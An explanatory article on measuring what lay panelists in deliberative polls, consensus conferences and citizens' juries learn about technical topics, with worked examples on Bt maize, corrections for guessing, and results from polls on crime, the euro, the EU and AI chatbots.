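# How Much Technical Material Lay Panelists Understand After Structured Deliberation

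## Lay panels and what they are asked to understand

A lay panel is a group of people without special expertise who study a public question, discuss it with a moderator's help and then give a verdict. Governments, universities and companies have convened such panels on nuclear reactors, hospital sites, modified food and, more recently, AI. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 such processes run by public authorities between 1979 and 2023 in 28 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. In Germany, organisers launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to *2025 review* (2026).

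In every format, the lay participants (here called panelists) first receive briefing material, which may be a booklet, video or fact sheet. They then question experts and discuss the matter among themselves before answering. Their answer alone does not show how much of the technical content they understood.

Interest in that gap has grown because some proposals for safe AI give people a similar task. In Eric Drexler's open agency model, AI systems draft competing plans under human guidance, and other systems help select among them. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* describes a scheme in which people rate how desirable possible futures are and an AI system plans accordingly. In such arrangements, people would judge the outcomes of plans they could not have made.

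### Four formats

A deliberative poll, which James Fishkin devised in 1988, surveys the same random sample before and after a weekend of instruction and discussion. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers poll the sample, send its members balanced briefing material and bring them together in one place. Small groups with trained moderators work out questions, competing experts and politicians answer them, and the panelists then fill in the original survey again. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material for a poll on AI that the lab ran with Meta (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). In the first poll, held in Manchester in April 1994, 301 people discussed crime policy for two days, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation methods. Later samples have often ranged from about 200 to more than 400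 people. The poll records panelists' opinions before and after deliberation, and they write no joint recommendation.

The consensus conference is much smaller and gives its members more control. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised the Danish parliament, developed it in 1987. Hamlett, in *Consensus Conferences*, describes a panel of twelve to fifteen people who meet over three weekends about a month apart. They spend the first weekend on background material overseen by a committee of experts and interested parties, and the second refining their concerns and drafting questions. At the third, experts from across the range of opinion answer those questions in public. The panelists then withdraw with a facilitator to write a report they can all accept, often working into the early hours. Involve's *Consensus Conference* adds that the panel chooses the witnesses as well as the questions,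 which gives it more say over what it learns than panelists have in most other formats.

Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center created the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971. A small panel hears witnesses and answers a question set by someone else, such as where to build a hospital. The Jefferson Center's *Components of a Citizens Jury* recommends fifteen to twenty-four jurors and three to six days. Some expert presenters supply background, others argue for a position, and all must reserve ample time for questions. The US Environmental Protection Agency lists information notebooks for jurors among the materials. The jurors write their recommendations in their own words. Canadian and Australian organisers have since run larger versions, usually with 36 to 45 people, and spread the meetings over several weekends because they think panelists learn better that way.

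Citizens' assemblies are the longest and most elaborate of the four. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* traces them to British Columbia in 2004, where the assembly met for about a year, a normal length by later standards. An independent group of researchers often assembles the evidence beforehand. Panelists hear experts, interest groups and affected people in person, and they can commonly ask for more information or more witnesses, which is one reason the gaps between meetings are long. They vote on a detailed set of recommendations, often with a minority report. Even a long assembly may spend little time on each subject, however. The Irish assembly of 2016–2018 took up five, among them abortion and climate change. An assembly of average length that divided its time evenly among five subjects would have less than four days for each, slightly less than the length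 of an average citizens' jury.

The averages below are from Česnulaitytė's data. The hours assume a seven-hour meeting day.

| Format | People per panel | Meeting days | Approximate hours | Weeks from first to last meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 28 | 2 |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 29 | 5 |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 132 | 47 |

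These figures cover only panels that a public authority commissioned, so they leave out most deliberative polls, which researchers ran as academic experiments. They may also understate the amount of teaching at consensus conferences, since the Danish timetable of three weekends comes to more than four days. A panel's label is a poor guide to what its members could have learned, and it is more useful to look first at how many days they met and what materials they received. Česnulaitytė reclassified five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries because of their design, and the Canadian "reference panel" is much the same as the Australian "citizens' jury".

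The formats also produce different evidence. In a deliberative poll, every panelist answers questions alone before and after deliberating, so researchers can include knowledge items (questions with a correct answer) and see what each person learned. A joint report shows what a group managed to write with experts available, but one or two well-informed members may have supplied all the technical passages.

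### Five levels of understanding

Britain's first national consensus conference met in London in November 1994 to consider how the country should regulate plant biotechnology. Its sixteen panelists included a road sweeper, an airline pilot, an A-level student and a retired engineer, as The Open University's *Consensus conferences* recounts. The organisers picked them at random from 400 people who had answered an advertisement for volunteers, according to The Independent, so all of them already wanted to take part. After two weekends of preparation they had seven key questions for the experts, Times Higher Education reported. One question they had planned to ask was why anybody needed the new technology at all. To judge the experts' replies, a panelist needs some idea of what existing methods achieve, how much the new one would add and what might follow from its use, none of which a definition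 of genetic engineering provides.

"Understanding" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to distinguish five levels. Maize with an added gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) can illustrate all five.

The least demanding task is recalling a fact, for instance that the added gene comes from a bacterium. This fact fits in one sentence of briefing material, and a panelist can repeat it without knowing what a gene is.

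Understanding a concept takes more than recalling facts. In Bt maize, for example, a gene carries the instructions for a protein, the plant makes the protein in its own tissue, and certain caterpillars die when they eat it. A panelist who understands this can work out things that the briefing material did not cover, such as that rinsing will not remove the protein as it might remove a spray. A panelist who believes that ordinary maize has no genes has missed the concept, even if they can recite many facts about Bt maize. Facts and concepts together make up conceptual knowledge, which means knowing that something happens, or what a term means, without knowing how much or how often.

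Panelists may also need numerical knowledge, which means knowing roughly how large a quantity is. A panelist may know that wind carries maize pollen into the next field but have no idea whether it fertilises closer to one seed in ten there or one in ten thousand, a difference that matters greatly to the neighbour. The panelist may likewise not know how much insecticide the farmer saves or the price of the seed. Panelists seldom need an exact figure, only an estimate that falls within a range that would support the same decision.

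Tracing a consequence means following several steps. For example, farmers plant Bt maize over a wide area and spray less, so caterpillars meet the maize's toxin in every field, all season. The few that tolerate it survive and breed, and after some years the toxin no longer protects the crop. Organic growers who never planted the maize also lose a means of pest control, because they spray their plants with the bacterium that makes the toxin. A panelist may accept each step and still need help connecting them. Specialists can miss such chains too. *Biotechnology in Crop Protection Public concerns* quotes a complaint that regulators who examine modified organisms case by case give too little thought to how those organisms might interact once they are in use.

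The most demanding level is weighing conflicting evidence. Suppose one field trial finds no harm to butterflies near Bt maize and another finds some. The first ran for only one season and was funded by a seed company. The second used more pollen than a real field margin receives. The panelist has to say which trial deserves more weight, why, and what result would change their mind. Hendriks (2005) describes a real panel, whose members included an artist, a stockbroker and a tarot reader, that faced "difficult and incomplete science" and polarised partisan views. After two preparatory weekends and three days of deliberation, the members produced a report, to their own surprise. The fact that they finished it does not show how well they weighed the science.

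The order runs roughly from less to more demanding, but panelists do not always master the easier kinds of understanding first. A panelist can memorise a percentage without knowing what it measures, or judge well which witness to believe but forget every figure by the evening.

### Learning, sufficiency and the quality of the verdict

Lars Klüver, who managed the first Danish consensus conference, told The Optimist Daily (2012) that lay people "don't really have a problem understanding what's going on" even when the technology is complicated. The article also credits the panelists with useful conclusions. Such remarks are common, and they conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the panelists learned, that they learned enough for the task, and that their verdict was good.

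To find out whether panelists learned, researchers need to measure the same people's understanding before and after deliberation, and preferably compare them with people who did not take part. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, for example, reports on an October 2025 deliberative poll in which the organisers compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67.

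Changes of opinion are a poor substitute for measuring what panelists understand. In a deliberative poll in Poznań on the future of the city's football stadium, the share of panelists who wanted the city to finance it fell from 27 to 7 percent, but this does not show which costs they had learned about. An unchanged opinion does not show that nobody learned anything, either. In its report on the poll with Meta, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also treats opinions that panelists kept after hearing the counterarguments as considered opinions, which seems right, because people can learn a good deal and find that it supports what they already thought.

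Whether panelists learned enough depends on what the organisers asked them to decide. A panel that must say whether shops should label Bt maize can probably manage with facts, concepts and a rough idea of the cost. If the question is whether farmers may plant it next to organic fields, the panelists also need to know magnitudes and follow the causal chain that leads to resistant caterpillars. So a panel can double its test score and still lack knowledge essential to its decision, while a panel whose members already knew the essentials can be well prepared even if its score doesn't rise.

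Sometimes the panelists settle this point themselves. In Wuppertal in 2016, a planning cell (a German format similar to a citizens' jury) of 48 residents spent four days considering a proposed cable car. Česnulaitytė recounts that they listed the arguments on both sides and then told the city to carry out a thorough cost-benefit analysis before deciding, in effect judging that the numbers they needed did not yet exist.

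Evaluators have often focused on things other than what panelists understand. Participedia's account of how to evaluate a consensus conference covers the choice of experts, the exchanges between experts and panelists, the moderation, the output and the effect on public debate, but it does not include a test of what the panelists know. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025) comes closer, with separate criteria for building participants' capacity, for knowledge claims and for the legitimacy of the outcome.

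Panelists can understand the technical material and still reach a poor verdict. Hamlett lists several ways this happens when citizens deliberate. They may fear whichever risk has lately been in the news, give a vivid danger more weight than its probability deserves, or come to believe a claim because others keep repeating it. He thinks good facilitators can correct the worst of these faults, and notes that most of the studies that found them looked at groups without a facilitator. At least in principle, a panel that understood very little may also reach a sensible recommendation by trusting a sound adviser. A government's decision to follow a panel's advice doesn't show whether the advice was good. In 2017, 471 South Koreans deliberated for three days on two half-built nuclear reactors and recommended that construction resume, and the government followed their advice.

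Part of any such verdict does not rest on technical knowledge. The Eubios Ethics Institute's *Food, plant biotechnology and ethics* points out that whether a change caused by biotechnology counts as a harm depends on human values. Two panelists may agree on how far Bt pollen travels but disagree about whether its presence in an organic field wrongs the grower. They disagree about an outcome judgement, which is a verdict on whether a plan's results are desirable, not on whether the plan would work. The Danish procedure separates outcome judgements from technical checks. Before publication, the experts point out any remaining technical errors in the panel's report but do not comment on the recommendations. This protects the panel's right to its own values, but it also means that the published text may be more accurate than the panelists' own understanding.

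## How to measure what panelists have learned

A panel's report may be better informed than its members, so researchers have to question each member alone to learn what they understand, usually with a short test before and after deliberation. In small health panels, researchers commonly substitute asking panelists whether they feel they understood, or searching transcripts for what the experts told them.

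### Writing and timing the test

The test should cover the facts that matter to the question put to the panel. The researcher can leave out a fact from the briefing material if a sensible panelist who believed the opposite would still reach the same verdict. Advocates on each side are well placed to check the list of facts, since they will notice if it omits one that helps their case.

Real tests often include questions that have little bearing on the panel's decision. Cor and Sood, in *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, list 23 deliberative polls from 1994 to 2011 and reprint many of their knowledge items. In Australia's 1999 poll on becoming a republic, one item asked how a prime minister could remove the proposed president, which matters a good deal to the choice. Others asked panelists to identify a senator and a trade union leader. Those items indicate how closely someone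 follows politics, and a average score for the whole test combines that with knowledge the verdict depends on.

Each level of understanding needs its own kind of item. For a panel on Bt maize, they might look like this:

| Level | Item | Answer that earns a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Where does the added gene come from? (four options) | A soil bacterium |
| Concept | Will washing a cob remove the toxin, and why? | No, because the plant makes it in its own tissue |
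| Number | Of 1,000 seeds in the nearest row of the next field, roughly how many will carry the gene? (four ranges) | The range containing the experts' estimate |
| Consequence | If every farm in the district plants Bt maize for ten years, what happens to the caterpillars? | Most die, the tolerant ones breed, and the toxin stops working |
| Conflicting evidence | Two trials disagree. Which deserves more weight, and what result would change your mind? | A relevant reason, such as the length of the trial, and a result that bears on it |

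The last two call for written answers, and whoever marks them should not know whether a panelist wrote them before or after deliberating. This takes time, and many organisers have used less demanding tests. The British polls on crime, Europe, the monarchy and the health service in the 1990s used true-or-false statements, for example that Princess Anne was next in line to the throne. A 1996 poll for CPL, a Texas electricity company, did test numerical knowledge by asking what share of a customer's bill paid for fuel, with answers in bands about ten percentage points wide.

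The first test should come before panelists receive the briefing material, or the researcher will miss whatever they learn from reading it. The second should come just before the vote, so that it measures what they knew when they decided.

A control group takes both tests on the same dates but does not deliberate. Suppose panelists rise from 40 to 60 percent correct while the control group rises from 40 to 46. Something other than the event, perhaps news coverage or having seen the questions before, probably accounts for 6 of the panelists' 20 points, which leaves 14 for the event. This subtraction is most convincing when the organisers recruit more people than they need and choose at random who attends. If the controls are people who declined the invitation, they may be less interested in the subject and so learn less from the news than the panelists do.

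A third test some weeks later shows how much the panelists have retained. If those who rose from 40 to 60 percent now score 52, they have kept 12 of the 20 points they gained. Forgetting matters little to the verdict of a weekend poll, which the panelists have already given, but it matters more in a citizens' assembly whose members hear about a subject in autumn and vote on it in spring.

### Correcting for guesses

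On a question with four options, a panelist who knows nothing still has one chance in four of being right. Let t be the share of panelists who know the answer and k the number of options. If all the others pick at random, a further (1 − t)/k of the panel will be right by luck, so the observed share of correct answers is p = t + (1 − t)/k. Solving for t gives the standard correction:

t = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

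If a panel rises from 40 to 60 percent correct on an item with four options, the corrected starting score is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20 percent, and the corrected final score is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 47 percent. The correction raises the gain from 20 points to about 27. On true-or-false items, it doubles the gain. The gain grows because more panelists were guessing the first time, so luck inflated the first score more. *Model Validation*, a guide to software for measuring learning, gives the same explanation.

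The formula is accurate only if everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses at random, and people often don't. A panelist who can rule out two of four options has an even chance of being right, so the formula overestimates the panel's knowledge. A widespread false belief makes the estimate too low. If only 10 percent choose the right answer out of four, the corrected score is minus 20 percent. The share of panelists who know the answer can't be negative, so a score like that is a sign that many of them believe one of the wrong answers.

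In *Guessing and Forgetting*, Cor and Sood (2016) use the test answers to estimate how often guesses succeed. They assume that nobody who knows an answer at the first test forgets it by the second. Under that assumption, anyone who is wrong at the second test did not know the answer either time, so any of them who were right at the first test had guessed. Their success rate at the first test therefore estimates how often a guess succeeds. Dividing the raw gain by one minus that rate gives the share of the panel that learned the answer.

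Three invented panels of 100 people show how much this can matter. In each, 40 panelists answer correctly before deliberation and 60 afterwards.

| Right, then wrong | Wrong both times | Estimated success rate of guesses | Knew before | Knew after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 10% | 33% | 56% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 20% | 47% |
| 16 | 24 | 40% | 0% | 33% |

The middle row matches the standard formula because guesses there are correct exactly one time in four. In the bottom row, 40 percent gave the correct answer at the start, although nobody knew it.

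When Cor and Sood applied a version of this model to data from deliberative polls, their estimates of learning were about 13 percent higher than the raw differences, so a measured gain of 10 points would become a little over 11. The adjustment also removed the gap in learning between men and women and halved the gap in what they knew beforehand, which suggests that unequal guessing had produced much of the apparent difference. *guess* (Sood and Cor 2026) is free software that performs the calculation.

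The assumption that panelists lose no knowledge between tests is reasonable for forgetting over a weekend, but less so for misinformation, because panelists may pick up false claims from one another. The model treats anyone who abandons a right answer for this reason as having only guessed, which exaggerates the panel's net learning. The assumption also fits poorly with a test several weeks later, when panelists have begun to forget.

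### What a "don't know" option changes

When a test offers "don't know" as an answer, the standard correction for guessing subtracts too much. Suppose 60 percent of a panel answer a four-option item correctly, 10 percent answer wrongly and 30 percent say they don't know. The standard formula gives 47 percent as the share who knew the answer. But if guesses are random, three in four are wrong, so 10 percent wrong answers means only about 3 percent of the panel guessed correctly and about 57 percent knew the answer.

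A "don't know" option can also create an apparent gain. Suppose 40 percent of panelists choose it at first on a question with four possible answers, and two days of discussion make them more willing to guess but no better informed. A quarter of their guesses will be right, and the score will rise by 10 points. Researchers should therefore report right, wrong and "don't know" answers separately for the tests before and after deliberation.

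Jeffery Mondak, a political scientist, has argued against offering a "don't know" option. He argues that willingness to guess depends partly on personality, so the option makes cautious people look more ignorant than they are. The experiments mostly count against him. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, found that "don't know" answers concealed little partial knowledge. Luskin and Bullock reached a similar result in a 2011 randomised experiment, and *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option* (2021) reports successful replications on two online survey platforms. Drawing on this literature, Cor and Sood put the share of people who know an answer but still mark "don't know" at roughly 3 percent.

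The exception was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, where respondents did hide knowledge. The replication attributes this to past quality checks that had taught them to avoid errors. Panelists who think the experts will see their marks might behave the same way, so it seems wise to tell them that nobody will grade them individually.

The percentage of people who answer "don't know" also gives some indication of how confident the others are. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) found that, across 161 survey questions, this percentage explained about half the variation in the others' average confidence. Researchers can also ask about confidence directly, as the evaluators of a US nanotechnology forum did, using the answers to weight their scores.

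### Normalised gain

A rise of 10 points means something different for a panel that started at 30 percent than for one that started at 85. Normalised gain allows for this by dividing the rise by the largest rise possible:

g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

A panel whose score rises from 40 to 60 percent has gained 20 of a possible 60 points, a normalised gain of 0.33. One that rises from 80 to 90 percent has gained 10 of a possible 20, a normalised gain of 0.50. The standard correction for guessing does not change normalised gain, because it enlarges the rise and the room for improvement by the same factor. This makes normalised gain useful for comparing true-or-false tests with four-option ones, as long as the guesses are random.

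The measure is best known from physics teaching. *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) used it to compare 62 introductory courses taken by 6,542 students. Traditional courses averaged 0.23 and interactive ones 0.48, according to a mailing-list message by Rick (2000). Montana State University's *Hake*, a guide for students writing up research, labels gains below 0.3 low and those above 0.7 high. These labels come from physics courses and do not show whether a panel knows enough to judge a reactor.

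In a small panel, the method of averaging matters. Suppose one panelist rises from 80 to 100 percent and another from 20 to 40. Their individual normalized gains are 1.0 and 0.25, which average 0.63. But the pair's average score rises from 50 to 70, a normalized gain of 0.40. Bao (2006) gives both formulas, and PhysPort's *Normalized gain* identifies the second as the official definition and warns that the two can differ quite a bit in small classes. A consensus conference is smaller than most classes, so its evaluators should state which formula they used.

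### How a score can mislead

Easy items leave little room for scores to improve. The 1998 British poll on health asked whether the proportion of old people in the country was getting larger, which many panelists presumably knew already. If 90 percent are right at the start, even perfect teaching can add only 10 points. Scores that bunch near the top on the first test are a sign of this ceiling. Easy items can also inflate the final average. A panel that scores 95 percent on six simple facts and 35 percent on four essential numbers averages 71 percent, which looks respectable unless the results are also reported item by item.

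Teaching to the test is harder to spot. If a question repeats a sentence from the briefing booklet, panelists can answer it by recognising the words. They will then do well on that question and much worse on one that puts the same point in a new setting, such as the question about washing a cob. The simplest precaution is to have someone other than the booklet's author write the questions and to keep the speakers from seeing them.

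Taking the first test can teach panelists something. They notice which questions they couldn't answer and listen for the answers when the experts speak. A control group measures only part of this effect, because its members see the questions twice but never hear the experts. To measure the rest, the researcher can hold back some items until the second test, or let a randomly chosen part of the panel skip the first test. If panelists do better on the items they had seen before than on equally hard new ones, the first test helped them.

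Dropout can raise a panel's average score even when nobody has learned anything. If fifteen of twenty panelists average 50 percent on the first test and the other five average 20 percent, the panel averages 42.5 percent. If those five leave early and the rest learn nothing, the panel averages 50 percent on the second test. Comparing only people who took both tests removes this false gain, but it doesn't show what the five who left had learned. The results should include the first-test scores of both those who left and those who stayed.

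Researchers can detect self-selection by also giving the first test to people who declined the invitation. If panelists score much higher than those people, their final score is a poor guide to what a cross-section of the public would reach. The public might not gain as much either, because people who volunteer for a weekend on plant genetics probably like learning about it.

Luck can also distort results when panels are small and tests are short. In a panel of fifteen, a rise from 40 to 60 percent on one item means that three more people got it right. On a test of ten true-or-false items, a panelist who guesses every answer has about a 17 percent chance of getting seven or more right, so a panel of fifteen such people would probably include two or three who looked competent. With four options per item, the chance falls below 1 percent.

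### Asking panelists whether they understood

Evaluators often ask panelists to rate their own understanding instead of testing them. *Evaluating the Quality and Impact of Online Patient Forums* (Apondo, Schickhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from two seven-hour forums on the governance of a German archive of genomic data. Before and after the forums, 26 participants from the cancer and rare-disease communities used a five-point scale to rate five statements, including "I understand how researchers get access to data in GDAs [genomic data archives]". The increase in ratings was statistically significant for all five, and the median rose from 3 to 4 on three of them.

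Participants rated their own understanding and did not answer questions about the archive, although the abstract calls the rise in their ratings a knowledge gain. Someone who was wrong about who approves data requests could still give the top rating. Statistical significance makes it unlikely that the ratings rose by chance, but it does not show whether they are accurate. Researchers could test knowledge by describing a drug company's request for data and asking participants who decides on it.

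The same data show both dropout and self-selection. Only 18 of the 26 completed both questionnaires, and 22 belonged to a patient organisation. The median rating for being well informed about patient involvement was already 4 out of 5 at the start.

Ratings can also fall as knowledge grows, because panelists who learn how complicated consent to medical research is may feel less sure that they understand it. Ratings are still worth collecting, since organisers can use them during the event to spot when people are lost. In a separate questionnaire, based on one from the OECD, 17 of the 19 respondents said they had understood the presentations well from the beginning. This suggests that the speakers were clear, but people can follow a clear talk and still be unable to use any of it an hour later.

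### Coding transcripts for expert information

Transcripts record how panelists use information, which multiple-choice tests and self-ratings can't show. Scott, Sims and colleagues (2019), in *Developing and applying a deductive coding framework to assess the goals*, drew on five published frameworks to compile eight questions for judging a community jury, another name for a citizens' jury. Two of the questions concern what the experts said. Coders look for places where panelists raise an expert's point without prompting, and where others then challenge, affirm or clarify it. The researchers call these responses enrichment of the deliberation.

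The framework was tried on a 2017 jury of ten Australians, which considered whether the health system should encourage family doctors to look for dementia in people over 50. One panelist retold a story about a patient who was clearly unsafe to drive but whom the doctor could not diagnose. Under the framework, this counted as citing expert information. It shows that the panelist remembered a relevant story, but not whether they knew how often an early test misses dementia or wrongly detects it.

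The example of enrichment is more troubling because it shows that an exchange can satisfy the coding rule and still leave the group more confused than before. A panelist recalls that experts have identified about 45 families in Australia and takes this to mean that family history hardly matters. Another suggests that many more families may be undiscovered. Somebody asks whether family history could reflect lifestyle, and others reply that it is simply genetics, which overlooks the diets and habits that families also share. The panelists are engaging with what they heard, but nobody works out what the figure of 45 means for a person whose mother had dementia.

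One of the older frameworks that Scott and colleagues drew on has a category for the use of incorrect information. Their own eight questions do not cover accuracy, so a panelist who misquotes an expert can still add to the evidence of learning.

In *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations*, Abukmail, Dennison and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to three British juries, with 24 people in all, that discussed using personal risk to decide who gets cancer screening. Two researchers coded the discussions and rated each of the framework's goals as very well, somewhat or not achieved. They rated enhancing participants' knowledge as somewhat achieved both online and in person, because panelists referred to what the experts had told them. The questionnaires before and after the juries gathered demographic details and feedback but did not test knowledge.

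In one example, a panelist compares a high-risk group of 2 percent with a low-risk group of 98 percent and calls the choice obvious because of cost. The figures came from an expert's presentation, but whether they support that conclusion depends on other quantities, including the price of the test and how many cancers would occur among the 98 percent. A panelist who understood the figures would have asked about those quantities.

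Coding a transcript also captures more about panelists who talk more. Both quotations that illustrate how the nine-member in-person jury used expert information come from the same panelist, and according to the paper, one dominant member often shaped that discussion. The transcript therefore provides little evidence of what the quieter members knew, whereas a test would have covered all nine.

Coders could learn more from the same transcripts by checking each cited claim against the recording of the expert, noting who made it, and judging whether the panelist's conclusion follows. The mistakes they find would also help whoever writes the next test. For example, the belief that family history is purely genetic would make a good wrong answer choice because real panelists have held it.

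## How much participants in deliberative polls learn

Panelists in deliberative polls usually answer more factual questions correctly at the end than at the start. In the polls below with average scores from before and after, the average rose by between 4 and 22 percentage points. Gains also differed widely between questions, and how much a panel's verdict is worth depends partly on which questions the panelists learned to answer.

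### Crime and the euro

The Manchester poll of 1994, the first deliberative poll, asked panelists what Britain should do about rising crime. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) studied what the panelists learned and how their views changed. Panelists spent a little over 11 hours in working sessions, including five and a half in small groups and five questioning experts and politicians.

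The panelists answered eight true-or-false items at recruitment and again at the end. Four were about the legal system. The share who knew that "Britain has a larger prison population than any other country in Western Europe" rose from 50 to 80 percent. The share who knew that Britain had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 percent. The share who knew that a local magistrates' court cannot hold a jury trial rose less, from 58 to 68 percent. Correct answers to the fourth item, which falsely stated that British courts could sentence a murderer to death, fell from 85 to 80 percent, so one panelist in five still did not answer it correctly after a weekend on crime policy. Luskin and colleagues write that the jury item was the one that did not improve, but their table shows that it was the death sentence item.

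The other four items covered general politics, such as the number of members of parliament, and scores on them barely changed. The researchers dropped one of these, about the electoral register, because it amounted to a trick question. The average score on the remaining seven items rose from 52 to 62 percent. The average on the legal items alone rose from 53 to 71 percent, which is a better guide to what panelists learned about crime because the event did not teach general political facts.

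Even the largest gains did not necessarily equip panelists to judge sentencing policy. The statement about the prison population concerns the total number of prisoners, which tends to be higher in countries with more people. A panelist could know the statement was true without knowing whether British judges were unusually quick to send people to prison, or whether prison reduced crime.

Luskin and colleagues had no randomly assigned control group, so news coverage may account for part of the rise. The panelists also knew more at the start than the people who took the first survey but did not come to Manchester, and were 7 to 11 points ahead on three of the four legal items.

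Denmark's August 2000 poll on adopting the euro allows a better estimate of what the event contributed. Andersen and Hansen (2002), in *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen*, tested 364 panelists at recruitment, on arrival, at the end of the weekend and about three months later. The panelists averaged 61 percent on seven items at recruitment, 75 percent on arrival and 83 percent at the end. A separate sample of about 1,000 Danes answered the same questions around the time of the event and averaged 62 percent, compared with 56 percent for the public at recruitment. The public probably gained those 6 points from the referendum campaign, which had begun in earnest between the two surveys. Subtracting 6 points from the panelists' gain of 22 leaves 16 for the poll, or a little less if the panelists followed the campaign more closely than the public did.

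Subtracting the public's gain from the panelists' gives very different results for individual items. At recruitment, 53 percent of panelists knew whether euro coins would have a national side, and by the end 94 percent did. But the public's score on that item rose by 27 points without any deliberation. The share of panelists who knew that Denmark could be fined for running too large a deficit if it joined the euro rose from 41 to 80 percent, while the public's score rose by only 2 points. Almost all of the panelists' gain on that item therefore came from taking part, including whatever they read beforehand. The possibility of a fine is also much more relevant to whether to join than the design of the coins.

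Panelists learned less about what would happen to Denmark's central bank. The options were that it would close, carry on much as before or become part of the European Central Bank. The share of correct answers rose from 59 to 66 percent by the end of the weekend. On average, panelists retained what they had learned, scoring 82 percent three months later. The referendum took place during those three months, and the last weeks of the campaign may have helped them remember. Even so, the share of correct answers on whether Denmark could still set its own taxes fell from 83 to 75 percent.

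### The question about the European Parliament

In 2007, a deliberative poll brought together 362 people from across the EU. In *On knowledge and democracy*, Matthews (2007) noted that after three days one group still wanted to ask the experts "what is the role of the European Parliament within the EU institutions". The question seems basic for a panel that had come to discuss the EU's future policies, and Matthews asked how much its members could have learned.

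The question is weak evidence. One group chose it, perhaps because a single member was confused and the others were polite. Panelists may also ask a basic question when they know the textbook answer but want to hear whether the experts agree on it. The question shows that some people thought the matter needed explaining, but not how many.

The test results are more informative. The organisers used nine multiple-choice questions, and Matthews reports a gain of 16 percent, apparently meaning percentage points. That is about one and a half more correct answers per person, so a panel could easily make such a gain while many members remained unsure what the Parliament does.

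The gain is also smaller than it looks, because the starting score came from the 3,500 people in the first survey and the final score from the 362 who attended. On arrival, the attendees already scored 10.9 points higher than the larger group. They may have prepared by reading, but they were also better educated, with 58 percent having attended university compared with 37 percent of the original sample. Only the remaining 5 points or so, about half a question per person, clearly represent learning during the event.

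Results on individual items lend some support to Matthews's worry. Panelists had held sessions on employment, yet only 19 percent could say at the end how the EU adopts employment laws, up from about 9 percent. Random guessing among five options would produce about the same result. Fewer than half knew the EU's role in employment benefits, although that share had risen by 18 points. The group's question therefore probably reflected a wider uncertainty about how EU institutions work.

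### Unemployment figures in Kaposvár

A smaller poll in Hungary allows a comparison of how much panelists learned about numbers and about other facts. In June 2008, 108 people from the Kaposvár region met for two days to discuss unemployment. *Knowledge Gain and Attitude Change during a Deliberative Poll* (Herman and Ignácz, 2022) analysed nine questions, each with four possible answers and a "don't know" option. Panelists averaged 2.7 correct answers at recruitment, 2.8 on arrival and 3.3 at the end, or 30, 31 and 37 percent.

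Herman and Ignácz call this gain minimal, and some of it may be luck. Between arrival and the end of the weekend, 52 panelists improved their scores, 25 stayed the same and 31 did worse. People rarely forget so much in two days, so many were probably guessing. There was also no control group to show whether some of the gain came from a national debate about work-related allowances, which was near one of its peaks at the time.

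Five of the items asked for a percentage, and panelists showed no statistically significant improvement on them. The published averages imply that the share of correct answers on these items rose from 23 to 26 percent, about what random guessing would produce. The other four items had answers in words, such as the name of a local town or village, and the share of correct answers on those rose from 38 to 50 percent. So the panelists learned some facts about their region but hardly any of its employment figures, although they needed at least a rough idea of those figures to judge how much any remedy could achieve.

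The briefing material may partly explain why panelists barely improved on the numerical questions. Its employment figures were for 2008 while the questions were about 2006, and panelists had to find some answers in a crowded graph. But they improved significantly on a set of three items whose answers were in long lists, two of them lists of place names, so awkward presentation probably isn't the whole explanation. The poll shows that overall scores can rise with almost no improvement on numerical questions, though one small poll can't show that panelists generally fail to learn numbers.

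### Polls on AI

In October 2023, Stanford ran a forum with Meta that tested panelists' knowledge of AI chatbots, which many of them had already used. The 1,545 panelists in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online for a weekend to consider 38 proposals about chatbots, including whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its answers. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives results for five knowledge items, all of which could be answered from the briefing material.

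Average scores on the five items rose from 36 to 48 percent in Germany, from 35 to 45 in Spain and from 41 to 50 in the United States, but only from 30 to 34 in Brazil. The organisers recruited each national sample separately, so the results are best read as those of four polls that used the same test.

Panelists improved most on the item "When AI chatbots have hallucinations, it means the following". A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. The share of correct answers rose from 40 to 60 percent in Germany and by about 16 points in both Spain and the United States. But even after deliberating, fewer than half of the panelists in each country chose an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and in Brazil the share fell slightly, from 38 to 37 percent.

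Another item asked what kind of data is used to train large language models, the systems behind these chatbots. At the end, 24 percent of Americans and 21 percent of Spaniards answered correctly. Yet agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data had risen by more than 11 points in both countries. Many panelists had apparently accepted this claim without knowing what the data were. They could be right about the bias but would struggle to judge whether a proposed remedy, such as restricting a chatbot to certain sources, would remove it.

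The section on knowledge lists the questions without their answer options, so it is hard to tell how close the wrong definitions were to the right one. For some items every option was partly correct, so low scores on those items may reflect strict marking more than ignorance.

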